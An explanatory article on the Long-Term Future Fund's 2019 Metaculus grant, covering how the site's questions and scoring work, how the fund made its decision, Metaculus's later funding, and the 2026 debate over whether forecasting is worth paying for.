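# The Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 Grant to Metaculus

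## Metaculus and the Long-Term Future Fund in early 2019

The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations, and its managers use them for grants meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In its April 2019 round, the fund gave the physicist Anthony Aguirre $70,000 to expand Metaculus, a forecasting website he had co-founded. Aguirre had asked for $150,000, and the fund held back the rest partly because nobody worked on the site full time.

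Aguirre, Greg Laughlin and Max Wainwright launched Metaculus in 2015. When Aguirre applied for the grant, the site had about 10,000 registered users, who had made more than 120,000 predictions on over 1,000 questions, according to the application printed in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019).

### How a question works

Almost everything on the site depends on how a question is worded. Any logged-in user can propose a question, and moderators select and edit the proposals. Metaculus's user guide gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, because two reasonable people could disagree about whether a collapse had happened. A better question asks what score the country will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050, a number that a named publisher will print. Each question has resolution criteria, which Metaculus compares to a legal contract.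 They are written in advance and specify what counts as each answer.

Forecasters answer a yes-or-no question with a single probability. They answer a question about a quantity or a date with a probability distribution, spreading 100% over the possible values and giving more to those they think more likely. One such question was about the average number of initial US jobless claims in July 2021, and the answer was 395,000. Some ranges are open-ended. The scale for a question about the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster ended on 29 March 2022. The booster had not launched by then, so the question resolved as later than that date.

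Metaculus combines individual forecasts into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight than old ones. The median is the middle forecast, so one extreme forecast has little effect on it. If five people say 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 99%, their average is about 37% but their median is 25%. The case for trusting such a number is that people have different information and make different mistakes, which partly cancel. Metaculus cautions that the mistakes don't cancel if the whole group is biased in the same direction. This is a real possibility on a site whose users are self-selected. From 2017, Metaculus also computed a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which took users' track records into account.

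Once the answer is known, an administrator resolves the question by ruling on how it turned out under the written criteria. Users can resolve only their own private questions. Sometimes nobody can establish the facts, or events overturn an assumption the question relied on. In 2019 Metaculus marked both kinds of question "Ambiguous", but since April 2023 it has marked the second kind "Annulled". Nobody receives a score for either kind.

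Metaculus differs from a prediction market in that it asks people for probabilities directly, and they stake nothing. On a prediction market such as Kalshi or Polymarket, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the share price serves as the probability. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes the site's forecasters as motivated by leaderboards, medals, some cash prizes and the wish to be right, and likens them to Wikipedia editors. A market can take a cut of the trading, but Metaculus is free and has no trading, so it has to find money elsewhere.

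### Calibration and scoring

Metaculus forecasters don't bet money, so the site needs another way to tell good forecasters from bad ones. One test is calibration, which measures how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives many different events a 70% chance, about 70% of them will happen. Metaculus reports that its community prediction is well calibrated and publishes the track record behind the claim.

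Calibration alone doesn't necessarily make forecasts useful, though. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A score has to reward people for going above 30% on days when it rains and below 30% on days when it doesn't, without giving them a reason to exaggerate their confidence.

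Metaculus bases its scores on the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It uses this rule because it is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best average score by reporting the probability they believe. Using the probability itself as the score would reward overconfidence. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows this with the question of whether a fair die will land on six, where the true chance is about 17%. If the score were the probability itself, a forecaster who honestly said 17% would score 0.72 on average, while one who said 5% would score 0.80. Under the logarithmic rule, 17% scores −0.45 on average, compared with −0.54 for 5% and −0.51 for 30%. The logarithmic rule also penalizes overconfidence heavily. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not.

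The main comparison between forecasters is the peer score. It takes a forecaster's log score, subtracts the log score of each other forecaster on the question, averages the differences and multiplies by 100. An older copy of the *Scores FAQ*, from 2024, writes the rule out in a form equivalent to this:

Peer score = 100 × (ln *p* − average of ln *pᵢ*)

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and the *pᵢ* are the probabilities the others gave to it.

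Suppose one forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and another gives it 60%. If the event happens, the first scores 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), about +29. If it does not, the score uses the probabilities they gave to "no", 20% and 40%, and the first scores 100 × ln(0.2/0.4), about −69. The second forecaster gets the opposite score, −29 or +69, because peer scores on a question always sum to zero. The first forecaster can lose more than twice as many points as he or she can gain, and gains points on average only if the true chance is above roughly 71%.

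The same forecast scores lower when other forecasters do better. If a third person forecasts 90%, the forecaster at 80% gets only about +8 when the event happens. These figures are for a single moment. Metaculus averages each person's scores over the whole period a question was due to stay open, counting zero for any time before their first forecast. If the two forecasts in the example had stood for only half of that period, the score of +29 would fall to about +14.

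Metaculus accepts only forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%, so the highest possible score on a yes-or-no question under this formula is 100 × ln(0.999/0.001), or 691. The current *Scores FAQ* lists the same maximum. The 2024 copy lists 996, the result with base-2 logarithms, although the formula beside it uses natural logarithms.

None of this was in place when the fund made its grant. The site then used Metaculus points, which it replaced in November 2023. Points were also a proper score, but they combined a reward for doing better than a flat 50% with a bet against the other forecasters, and the number of points at stake grew with the number of people on the question. Points did not sum to zero, so when the crowd was right, the average player gained, and someone who merely followed a strong consensus still gained a little. A points total from 2019 is therefore a weaker measure of relative skill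 than a run of peer scores.

### Aguirre and the company

Aguirre is a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Before Metaculus, he co-founded the Foundational Questions Institute, which supports research in fundamental physics, and the Future of Life Institute, which he now runs and which works on the risks and benefits of powerful technologies, especially AI. Laughlin is an astrophysicist and Wainwright is a data scientist. Aguirre's reputation and contacts were useful to a small website, but he also had other commitments.

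Metaculus is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to public aims. It announced the change in September 2022 (Metaculus, 2022). The charter commits the company to developing the communities of forecasters and forecasting researchers, informing the decisions of organisations that serve the public, and making forecasts of public interest easier to access. Its staff are to report on these aims every year. Dan, who became chief technology officer around then, told prospective recruits that the company paid salaries and equity.

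Metaculus's earlier legal form is less clear because the 2022 announcement does not name it, but it was probably already a company in 2019. The fund manager Oliver Habryka posted a version of the grant announcement on a discussion forum as *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019). In the comments, one reader who tallied other people's doubts called Metaculus a "forecasting company" and noted the view that an equity investment might suit it better than a grant. Another reader raised the same point with Habryka about a different forecasting project in the round. He replied that it would be legally awkward for the fund to own part of someone else's organisation, and that he did not know whether the fund's charitable status allowed it. The fund listed the Metaculus grant under Aguirre's own name.

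### How the fund decided

The Long-Term Future Fund is part of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Donors pay into the fund and leave the choice of grants to its managers. In early 2019 it had five voting managers: Habryka, Matt Fallshaw, Helen Toner, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu. They had other jobs, and Habryka said he was not paid for his work on the fund. The managers could only recommend grants, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, had to approve the grants and pay them out.

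The managers opened applications for about a month, then reopened them for another two weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived. They received almost 100 applications. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, by a later chair of the fund, a typical round in 2019 and 2020 drew around 50 applications and paid out about $450,000. This round was therefore roughly double the usual size, but the fund had no more managers than usual to read the applications.

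Habryka described the procedure when a reader asked. The managers and two advisers, Nick Beckstead and Jonas Vollmer, scored each application in a spreadsheet from −5 to +5, working mostly independently and abstaining where they had a conflict of interest. Every application with at least one supporter then went to a series of video meetings. Between meetings the managers spoke to some of the applicants, contacted references and debated disagreements in pairs, and many of them changed their scores. Almost every grant they made ended with at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3.

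Some of the managers, including Habryka, disliked the result because adding up scores favoured applications that everyone thought vaguely good over ones that somebody was excited about. So in the second half of the review they tried another method. Each manager proposed how to spend 15% of the budget and, separately, how to spend 45% of it. The managers funded the 15% proposals largely on the proposer's judgement unless a colleague vetoed them, then added grants from the 45% lists until the money ran out. With five managers, up to three quarters of the budget could in principle have been spent on individual judgement. In practice, the two methods produced nearly the same list. The managers went with the second list, which added one grant and dropped another.

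Habryka did not say which grants came from which list. A 15% share of everything the managers recommended that round comes to about $138,000, so one enthusiastic manager could have secured a $70,000 grant to Metaculus if nobody objected. The published reasons do not show which list the grant came from either, because the manager keenest on a grant usually wrote it up. Habryka wrote up Metaculus, and he warned readers that his write-ups gave his own view, which was only a fraction of the fund's assessment.

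Lack of time also shaped the list. Habryka said one common reason he turned people down was that their plans seemed good but he could not assess the applicants without many more hours of work. He acknowledged that this tilted the grants towards people the managers had already dealt with in some way.

The managers recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. CEA paid 21 of them, worth $875,150. One of the other two did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, and a private donor funded the second before CEA had decided on it. Aguirre's $70,000 was 8% of the total. Only the Center for Applied Rationality, a charity that runs workshops on reasoning, received more, with $150,000. Ozzie Gooen, who was building his own forecasting tool, also received $70,000.

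The Long-Term Future Fund gives 21 March 2019 as the payout date, although it calls the round April 2019. The grant was probably not paid that day, because when Habryka answered questions under his forum post in April, he still guessed that CEA would be unable to make one or two of the grants.

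## What Metaculus asked for and why the fund paid less than half

In his application, Aguirre presented Metaculus as a working site that needed money to grow. The site's registered users had made an average of about 12 predictions each. Many people sign up for a website and never return, so the active forecasters had probably made far more than 12 each.

In the short term, Aguirre wanted Metaculus to serve people in science, technology and especially effective altruism who already used forecasts or wanted to get better at making them. He hoped well-calibrated forecasts would then improve the decisions of individuals and groups. His long-term goal was a widespread culture of making accurate predictions and being accountable for them.

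Aguirre proposed two expansions. The first was a set of tools to help users share information, including private messages, notifications, private groups and a way to follow predictions, so that people could form "micro-teams" on a single question. He also wanted to give users incentives to share. Users had some reason not to, since the site's points were partly a bet against other forecasters, and posting a useful discovery helped their competitors. The second expansion would link the questions into a network.

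### Linked questions

Suppose question X asks whether a parliament will approve a new bridge by June, and question Y asks whether builders will start work on it by December. Forecasters give approval a 40% chance. They think work has a 50% chance of starting in time if parliament approves the bridge, and no chance otherwise. The forecast for Y should be 40% × 50%, or 20%. If the governing party announces its support and the forecast for X rises to 80%, the forecast for Y should rise to 40%. On a site without links between questions, Y stays at 20% until its forecasters hear the news and come back. With a link, the site could alert them or adjust the forecast automatically.

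The application gave the example of a link where Y happens only if X happens, but X can happen without Y. Such a link also makes mistakes easier to spot, because Y can never be more likely than X. If the site shows 30% for X and 35% for Y, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

Most events are linked more loosely, and the general rule is:

P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y if X) + (1 − P(X)) × P(Y if not X)

If there is a 10% chance that builders start even without approval, perhaps under an older permit, the same news raises the chance of Y from 26% to 42%. The calculation assumes the news changes only the chance of X. If the party won votes for the bridge by promising to delay construction, somebody has to notice that the 50% should fall too.

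Somebody also has to decide which questions to link, because a thousand questions make 499,500 possible pairs, most of them pointless. Aguirre proposed that users state the links they saw and that the site infer others from users' behavior. He hoped the crowd would eventually build a single numerical model of how events depend on each other, and that new information would spread through it.

### What Metaculus built later

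Metaculus built some of the sharing tools. Its undated list of new features includes private notes, reminders that alert users to big changes in the community prediction, and private questions that users can share with invited people, who get their own community prediction. Some of these features may be older than the grant. The list has no entry for private messages or micro-teams. According to *christian's shortform*, a series of short forum posts with Metaculus news, Metaculus later let users set one notification to cover shifts in the community prediction, new comments and approaching closing dates. Metaculus also tried out "communities", which it described as hubs for forecasters.

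The network took longer. Metaculus took a first step in early 2023 with conditional pairs, which ask forecasters for the probability of an event if some other event happens and its probability if that other event does not. In the example in Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), forecasters gave Alphabet, Google's owner, a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in value if Bing, Microsoft's search engine, reached 5% of the search market, and a 44% chance if it did not. By the rule above, even news that took Bing's success from impossible to certain should move the Alphabet forecast by only 12 points. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition comes true, so nobody learns how accurate the other one was.

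In May 2023, Metaculus extended conditional questions to numbers and dates (christian, 2023, *Metaculus Introduces Conditional Continuous Questions to Explore Relationships Between Events*). Conditional forecasts don't show whether one event would cause another, which matters to anyone using them to choose a policy. The gap between 56% and 44% need not mean that Bing's growth would hurt Alphabet, because some third development could both help Bing and hurt Alphabet. Metaculus' *Predictions as Public Works Project* suggested asking forecasters directly how much one event would affect another, although no later event can resolve such a question.

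Metaculus introduced question links as an experimental feature in August 2025. Six months later, *Announcing the Question Links Contest for Metaculus's Spring Cup, $5k Prize Pool* (Hickman, 2026) described a contest to see what a dense network of them could do. Participants drew links between questions in a forecasting tournament, or from outside questions to those in it. Metaculus gave each participant a bot, an AI system that forecasts without human help, that used their links. When the bot changed its forecast on one question, the change fed into its forecasts on dependent questions. The $5,000 in prizes depended on how each bot's total peer score compared with that of a bot without links.

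This is close to what Aguirre described in 2019, except that each bot used one person's links, while he wanted a single model built from everyone's. It also came about seven years after his application, so the fund's $70,000 is very unlikely to have paid for it.

### Habryka's reasons and doubts

When Habryka explained the grant in the Long-Term Future Fund announcement, he wrote about the existing site and the people running it, and did not discuss either expansion.

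Habryka was generally excited about platforms that coordinate intellectual work, especially on subjects that matter for the long-term future. He thought Metaculus had for some years helped people forecast important events. It also let them practise forecasting and show how good they were at it, and he expected that skill to become more relevant. He was also impressed by how readily the team helped organisations working on existential risk, meaning threats that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, by providing software and helping them get forecasts on questions they cared about. He gave a specific example only for this last reason, a private site that the team was helping to set up. He did not name any decision that a Metaculus forecast had improved, although better decisions were one of Aguirre's goals.

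Habryka's main worry was that nobody worked on Metaculus full time. He believed that projects like this go much better with a "champion", one person devoted entirely to the project, and Aguirre did not seem able to be that person. Without a champion or a dedicated team, Habryka expected Metaculus to struggle. He was not very confident of this, because he did not know Aguirre well and had not investigated the project thoroughly. Metaculus had attracted 10,000 users in about four years without a full-time leader, but building the two expansions would probably have taken more work than keeping the site going.

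Habryka was also concerned about competition from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting project co-led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that had won a tournament sponsored by US intelligence agencies. He had the sense that Metaculus, which had far fewer people and resources, suffered from this competition.

These doubts explain why he held back part of the money, but he did not say how he arrived at $70,000. He wrote that he was not confident enough to recommend the full $150,000, but could imagine strongly recommending it if Metaculus found a competent champion. One of the main purposes of the grant was to let Metaculus hire one, ideally someone who could also program or design the site, so $70,000 may be roughly the cost of one employee for a year. In the same round, Gooen asked for $70,000 to hire a software engineer.

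Aguirre asked for money to build features. The fund made the grant partly in the hope that he would hire a leader, but did not require him to. Recipients had to spend the money on the project they had applied for and follow CEA's legal conditions, and Habryka said Metaculus should otherwise use it as it saw fit.

Paying part of the request was a reasonable way to limit the risk, since the fund could add more once a champion had arrived. But it may also have made a champion harder to recruit. Gooen wrote in his application that engineers are costly and that more guaranteed funding would help him offer possible hires some security. Metaculus, which had the same problem, received less than half of what it requested.

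### The general case for forecasting platforms

Habryka did not have time to explain his general views on forecasting in the Metaculus entry, so he referred readers to his entry on Gooen. Gooen was building Foretold, an application for forecasting with full probability distributions. He had earlier built Guesstimate, a spreadsheet in which every cell holds a distribution.

In that entry, Habryka argued that people trying to improve the long-term future did not know what counted as progress or which problems they needed to solve. He thought that finding out would require many people to work on the same problems together and record what they learned, and that existing websites for this could be much better. He ran such sites himself, including the discussion forum LessWrong. He found forecasting platforms especially promising because of research by Tetlock and the economist Robin Hanson. Tetlock's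 work, as Habryka summarised it, showed that a simple prediction platform could outperform institutions such as the CIA, and Hanson had shown how prediction markets could help with several interesting problems.

Tetlock's results are good evidence that a crowd can forecast well, but weaker evidence that better forecasts would help people who don't yet know which questions to ask, the problem Habryka's argument began with.

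Habryka's biggest concern was that people might not use the platforms. A team under Matt Fallshaw, one of the fund's managers, had built a site called PredictionBook and found it hard to attract users. Guesstimate, which Habryka thought was well made, faltered for the same reason. He did not want to draw strong conclusions from these cases, since he expected many failures on the way to a good platform. He cited the Good Judgment Project, the rival that worried him in the Metaculus entry, as a platform that consistently had many forecasters. He did not cite Metaculus as another example, though it had 120,000 predictions.

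Gooen received everything he asked for, while Aguirre received 47% of his request. Habryka had often dealt with Gooen in person and generally found his judgement good. He could not say the same of Aguirre, which may account for much of the difference in funding.

### How far AI figured

Habryka mentions AI once in his entry on Metaculus, in a bracketed remark that the team was helping Jacob L. and Ben Goldhaber set up a private version of the site focused on AI. Aguirre does not mention it in the part of his application that the fund published. The fund's managers may have had AI in mind, since it was one of the long-term risks they cared about most, but Habryka based his argument for the grant on the value of forecasting in general.

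The link to AI is much clearer in the entry for Jacob L., who received $27,000. He wanted to build a private platform to connect AI safety and policy researchers with people who forecast as well as "superforecasters", Tetlock's term for those with exceptional records. He had left a master's programme because he thought the project could succeed only if he worked on it full time. Habryka believed the same about Metaculus. Habryka did not assess Jacob L.'s grant in detail. Two other organisations had already backed the project, and Jacob L. had applied only because of logistical problems with other funders.

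The grants to Aguirre, Gooen and Jacob L. came to $167,000, about 19% of the money CEA paid out in the round.

### What readers said

The grant got little attention in the comments on Habryka's forum post, *Long-Term Future Fund*. When someone suggested that the fund invest instead of making grants, Gooen replied that Metaculus was the only company among the three forecasting projects, and that the legal work was probably not worth it for about one such case a year. The reader who tallied the objections noted a worry that the forecasting projects would duplicate each other, and counted Metaculus among four grants, totaling $138,000, that commenters thought too uncertain to justify. The projects did overlap, but they also cooperated on the private AI site.

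Nobody responded to Habryka's doubts about a champion or Good Judgment. Readers argued at much greater length about a $28,000 grant to give copies of a Harry Potter fan fiction to math competition participants.

When a reader asked about plans to follow up on the grants, Habryka said the managers had too little time to check on everyone. He expected to look closely at past grants when their recipients applied again.

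### The second grant

In April 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Aguirre another $65,000 to make Metaculus useful and available to effective altruist and other organisations. In the fund's *April 2020* (2020), Habryka quoted his earlier doubts at length, then described what had changed.

As far as Habryka knew, Metaculus now had a full-time champion, Tamay Besiroglu, which removed the main objection within about a year. He did not say whether the first grant had paid for Besiroglu, so it is unclear whether the grant deserves credit. Metaculus was also not without a champion for long enough to show whether he had been right to expect trouble.

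Habryka now saw significant advantages for Metaculus over Good Judgment. Its users could enter probability distributions, and the people who chose its questions were much better at producing forecasts he cared about. He guessed that others working on global catastrophes would agree. He was judging how useful Metaculus was to people like him, and did not compare the two platforms' accuracy or return to the gap in money and staff.

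The fund manager had become somewhat more familiar with Metaculus, having thought a lot more about it and used the site more himself. He was broadly very happy with its progress. But he was judging his own earlier recommendation, and he warned that his explanations in that round were less detailed than before.

The two grants together came to $135,000, or 90% of what Aguirre first requested. Habryka did not say how much Metaculus asked for in 2020.

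### Sempere's review

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, a 2021 outside review by Nuño Sempere, covered the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Gooen, himself a grantee, suggested the review. Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each recipient and judged the results, mostly without contacting anyone, which he described as getting 80% of the value for 20% of the time. Every recipient had had at least two years to produce something.

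| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as he expected. Among the 17 grants he could find enough about to judge, the share was 65%. The difference matters because when he followed up on some recipients with little online presence, he found they had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

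Sempere left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. He did not name them, and he kept most of his verdicts private to avoid hurting people with judgements that might be wrong. He published only two examples, and neither was Metaculus. Its grant could be among the 23 or the five he left out.

In one example, he rated a grant for Robert Miles's videos about AI safety more successful than expected, because average views had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. He added that the real test was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which was hard to measure. A review of Metaculus would face the same problem, since counting forecasts is much easier than finding decisions they improved.

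Sempere also noticed that recipients did significantly better when they had already done the kind of work they proposed. Metaculus had been running for about four years when Aguirre applied, so by that pattern its grant was one of the safer ones.

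## Who paid for Metaculus afterwards, and whether it was worth it

After the fund's April 2019 round, Metaculus found a much larger backer in Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that works on global health as well as catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy began with a contract in July 2019 and had committed more than $11 million by April 2024.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
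| July 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $100,000 | Forecasting the future of machine learning |
| May 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $5,500,000 | Improving the platform and services, to help people plan for extreme risks such as those from AI and synthetic pathogens |
| April 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $3,000,000 | Improving the platform, for more accurate forecasts and better decisions on AI, biosecurity and pandemics |
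| April 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $2,750,000 | The same as in 2023 |
| Undated | Open Philanthropy | $532,400 | Tournaments comparing the forecasts of people and large language models |

These awards come to $11,882,400, about 170 times the fund's $70,000. Open Philanthropy left the date of the tournament grant blank in its list, but it must have made the grant before November 2025, when it became Coefficient Giving, because it published the grant under its old name. The total may be higher, because Open Philanthropy does not usually publish its contracts and made an exception for the one in 2019.

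About 95% of the money was for the platform. In 2022 Open Philanthropy expected that it and its grantees would use the improved tools in their planning. Two years later, its *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* credited Metaculus with a strong forecasting record and mentioned that Metaculus also offered forecasting services to organisations. These notices, only a paragraph or two long, give better decisions as a reason to pay for forecasts but don't name a decision that Metaculus had improved.

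### Other donors and clients

Metaculus also looked for money elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant recommendations for wealthy donors. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn as the donor, advised by twelve evaluators. A companion page, *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, lists Metaculus beside figures of $90,000 and $100,000. That page suggests organisations other donors could support, so it does not prove that anyone gave Metaculus money. SFF's published 2026 recommendations include Sage Future, which builds forecasting tools, but not Metaculus.

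Metaculus also has paying clients, but the amounts are mostly private. One of its top forecasters wrote in a 2026 forum discussion that the investment firm Bridgewater was paying for a contest on the site for the third year in a row, and was reportedly contacting the best contestants. The contest may be worth the money to Bridgewater as a way to find recruits, even if the firm never uses the forecasts.

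### Whether the fund's money made a difference

The reader who tallied objections to the April 2019 round also estimated that individual donors and larger grantmakers such as Open Philanthropy would have missed 20 of the 23 recommended grants, worth $673,150. The reader did not list the 20, but a stricter count removed the four questioned grants, including the one to Metaculus, and left 16, so Metaculus must have been among the 20.

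The reader got to 20 by setting aside $250,000 for better-established organisations and assuming that nobody else would have found the rest. That assumption is reasonable for a student or an independent researcher but weaker for an established website run by a well-known physicist. The reader did not report asking any other funder.

Open Philanthropy's contract makes the guess look even weaker. By July 2019 Open Philanthropy, a larger grantmaker, had noticed Metaculus, and it paid $100,000, more than the $80,000 the fund had held back. Carl Shulman, an outside adviser who was barred from recommending organisations he was affiliated with, had proposed the contract.

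But the contract doesn't show that Open Philanthropy would have paid for what Aguirre wanted in 2019. It covered work on only one subject, and Open Philanthropy's first published grant for the platform came almost three years later. The fund's grant may also have helped Metaculus win the contract, by improving the site or making the team look like a safer choice. To settle the question, someone would need to know who else Aguirre had approached and what he would have done without the $70,000.

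Open Philanthropy would presumably have given the later millions to somebody else if Metaculus had not received them. So if the grant did help Metaculus attract that money, the gain would depend on whether Metaculus did more good with it than the next applicant would have.

### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Open Philanthropy eventually created a separate grant programme for forecasting, which became Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund. A commenter in the 2026 discussion said it gave out $15.9 million in 2025.

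Around the start of 2026 the fund was still planning to spend more. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* invited projects using AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, and offered $8–10 million for applications received by 6 February. Companies had to meet a higher standard than non-profits, which would have counted against Metaculus. Applicants also had to consider whether anyone could act on a forecast. The grantmaker gave the example of a candidate's chance of winning an election rising from 45% to 60%, which most people could not act on.

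On 25 February Coefficient Giving added a notice that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. It would still assess the applications, but expected to fund fewer of them than it had announced. The fund has been inactive since 30 March. Coefficient Giving says it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Neither notice gives a reason for the closure, so it is not clear that Coefficient Giving had lost faith in forecasting.

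The change could still matter a lot to Metaculus. A forecasting website that applies to an AI fund presumably has to compete with other work on AI and can no longer count on a budget set aside for forecasting. One commenter welcomed this because he expected it to make the remaining forecasting grants more useful.

### The 2026 dispute

In late April 2026, about a month after the fund closed, Marcus Abramovitch (2026) argued in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that effective altruists should stop paying for forecasting. He wrote that he had ranked first for about a year on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. He said he would have gained status if people thought forecasting was useful, but he had come to think it was mostly a game.

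Abramovitch estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, enough that they should be able to point to results, as other causes could. Animal charities had got hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, and the Against Malaria Foundation had saved about 200,000 lives. But he knew of hardly any case where a forecast had demonstrably improved an important decision. If forecasts were so valuable, he would have expected most of the money to go to teams of forecasters or to markets on important questions, but it had gone largely to platforms and tools.

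He also anticipated the defence that forecasting was unlikely to succeed but could bring huge benefits. He replied that funders who make such bets have to stop when the benefits don't come. He suspected they had carried on because forecasting had become part of the movement's culture, and because it is fun and feels like work.

The $100 million is a rough estimate, which Abramovitch later raised to about $125 million. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of his post, a member of the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, denied his claim that it had received millions. Abramovitch answered that he had added up figures from Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets and would correct the post. He also wrote that Metaculus "continues to receive millions of dollars per year". That fits the grants from 2022 to 2024, but the last dated grant in Open Philanthropy's list is from April 2024. If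 the $100 million is about right, Open Philanthropy's grants to Metaculus account for roughly an eighth of it.

Josh Rosenberg, who co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute with Tetlock and runs it, wrote the longest reply and acknowledged that he had a stake in the matter. He said the institute's research had informed AI companies' safety policies and that the institute had used it to advise senior US national security officials, but he could not share most of the details. He did say that the institute had done commissioned research to guide Coefficient Giving's grants. He thought the fair comparison was with think tanks and public data projects, whose benefits are also spread thinly and hard to measure.

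Abramovitch offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the private evidence. He accepted that the benefits were hard to measure but thought the institute should still try. He suggested it could estimate how much a changed decision was worth and how much more likely its work had made the change. He also asked when, if ever, Rosenberg would think it reasonable to give up.

Even if Rosenberg is right, his reply does little to show that funding Metaculus was worthwhile. He was defending research that collects forecasts from selected experts, and he argued partly that ordinary forecasting platforms don't do this. He wrote that policymakers want to hear from experts they already rely on and cannot easily cite a platform's crowd forecasts in a government report.

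Habryka, who had recommended the 2019 grant, said he consulted Manifold and other prediction markets every week when making decisions, and guessed that many other people found them useful in the same way. When Abramovitch and others pressed him to name a specific decision, he said he had used markets on nuclear war to set the threshold for evacuating Lighthaven, the conference venue he runs in Berkeley, and to decide what emergency supplies to keep there. He had also built a small website to text its subscribers if the market probability of a nuclear launch rose above 90%.

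Habryka's 2019 write-up lacked an example like this. Abramovitch found it interesting and later called it probably the best defence he had heard, but it did not change his mind. There has been no evacuation, so we can't tell whether Habryka chose a good threshold. He was also talking about prediction markets rather than Metaculus.

Another commenter objected to using markets this way because people have little reason to bet on a catastrophe if they couldn't spend their winnings afterwards. The commenter guessed that if a nuclear weapon destroyed a major city, there was at least a 25% chance of a wider collapse that would make money worthless. If the true chance of such an attack were 4%, the market price might settle near 3%, because traders could expect a useful payout in only three quarters of the cases where it happened. Metaculus forecasters don't bet money, but they wouldn't care much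 about their scores after a collapse either.

### Starting the platform and funding it later

A reply published on LessWrong on 28 April disagreed with Abramovitch mainly about the early money. Its author thought the money spent starting platforms like Metaculus and Manifold had paid off extremely well. He wrote, without giving a source, that tens of thousands of people used them for information every day. He added that anyone could ask the crowd a question for free. He compared the platforms to Wikipedia, which he considered a much better use of money than hiring teams of encyclopedia writers. But he agreed with Abramovitch that tens of millions of dollars more would probably not bring a great return.

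The two pieces were closer than their titles suggest. Much of the argument is about two separate decisions, one to help a small website grow when it had little money and the other to give an established one several million dollars at a time.

The fund's two grants and the 2019 contract total $235,000, and they are the only outside funding for Metaculus before 2022 that the funders' published records confirm. Abramovitch estimated that about $5,000 given to the right charity saves a child's life. To match that, the early money had to do as much good as saving 47 children, and Open Philanthropy's $11.9 million as much as saving about 2,400. One commenter objected to such comparisons because people who give money to protect the long-term future would not otherwise have spent it on malaria. The alternative was more likely another grant for AI safety. That makes it harder to put a number on how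 much good the money had to do, but the later money still had to do about 50 times as much as the early money.

The Wikipedia comparison also needs care because Metaculus was already running when it received the 2019 grant. Even if starting Metaculus was an excellent investment, the fund can take credit only for what its grant added.

Whether the later millions were worth it depends on how much they improved Metaculus. More users may not have made its forecasts much more accurate. The economist Eva Vivalt, who studies forecasts of research results, wrote that even five forecasts give much of the benefit of a crowd, and ten give more. Her forecasters tend to know the subject, though, and another commenter doubted that technical questions on Metaculus benefit as much.

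Some questions on Metaculus don't get enough attention. One user who had written questions because they wanted the answers said the forecasts tended not to change their mind, since few people had made them. This user wanted funders to pay forecasters to work on important questions. Abramovitch said funders would be doing something close to this if forecasts were valuable. Metaculus pays its Pro Forecasters, but Open Philanthropy's notices don't show how much of the platform money went to them.

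The Swift Centre member who had corrected Abramovitch thought it was worth spending hundreds of thousands of dollars to maintain sites like Metaculus as a public good. He expected real-money markets to replace most of what these sites do, but not all, because many useful questions would never attract enough trading. The 2024 grant alone was about three times the top of the range he gave. Another Swift Centre forecaster liked Metaculus but wrote that it had received a lot of money in five years and "not clearly changed much".

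Some people have clearly benefited. A lawyer wrote that he could never have worked with the research group Epoch AI if he had not been one of the best forecasters on Metaculus. He went on to co-write a report on how fast robot production could grow. The best count anyone offered is Abramovitch's guess that only five to ten previously unknown people, and at most 25, had got jobs this way across all forecasting sites.

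Even if returns so far were poor, further funding could still be worthwhile. One commenter imagined that the first $100 million had produced only $10 million of value, but that another $10 million would raise the total to $30 million. The extra money would then produce $20 million of value, twice its cost, although the programme as a whole would still have lost money. The arithmetic is right, but funders would need a reason to expect the next grant to do so much better than the earlier ones. Abramovitch remarked that people make a similar argument about almost any poor funding decision.

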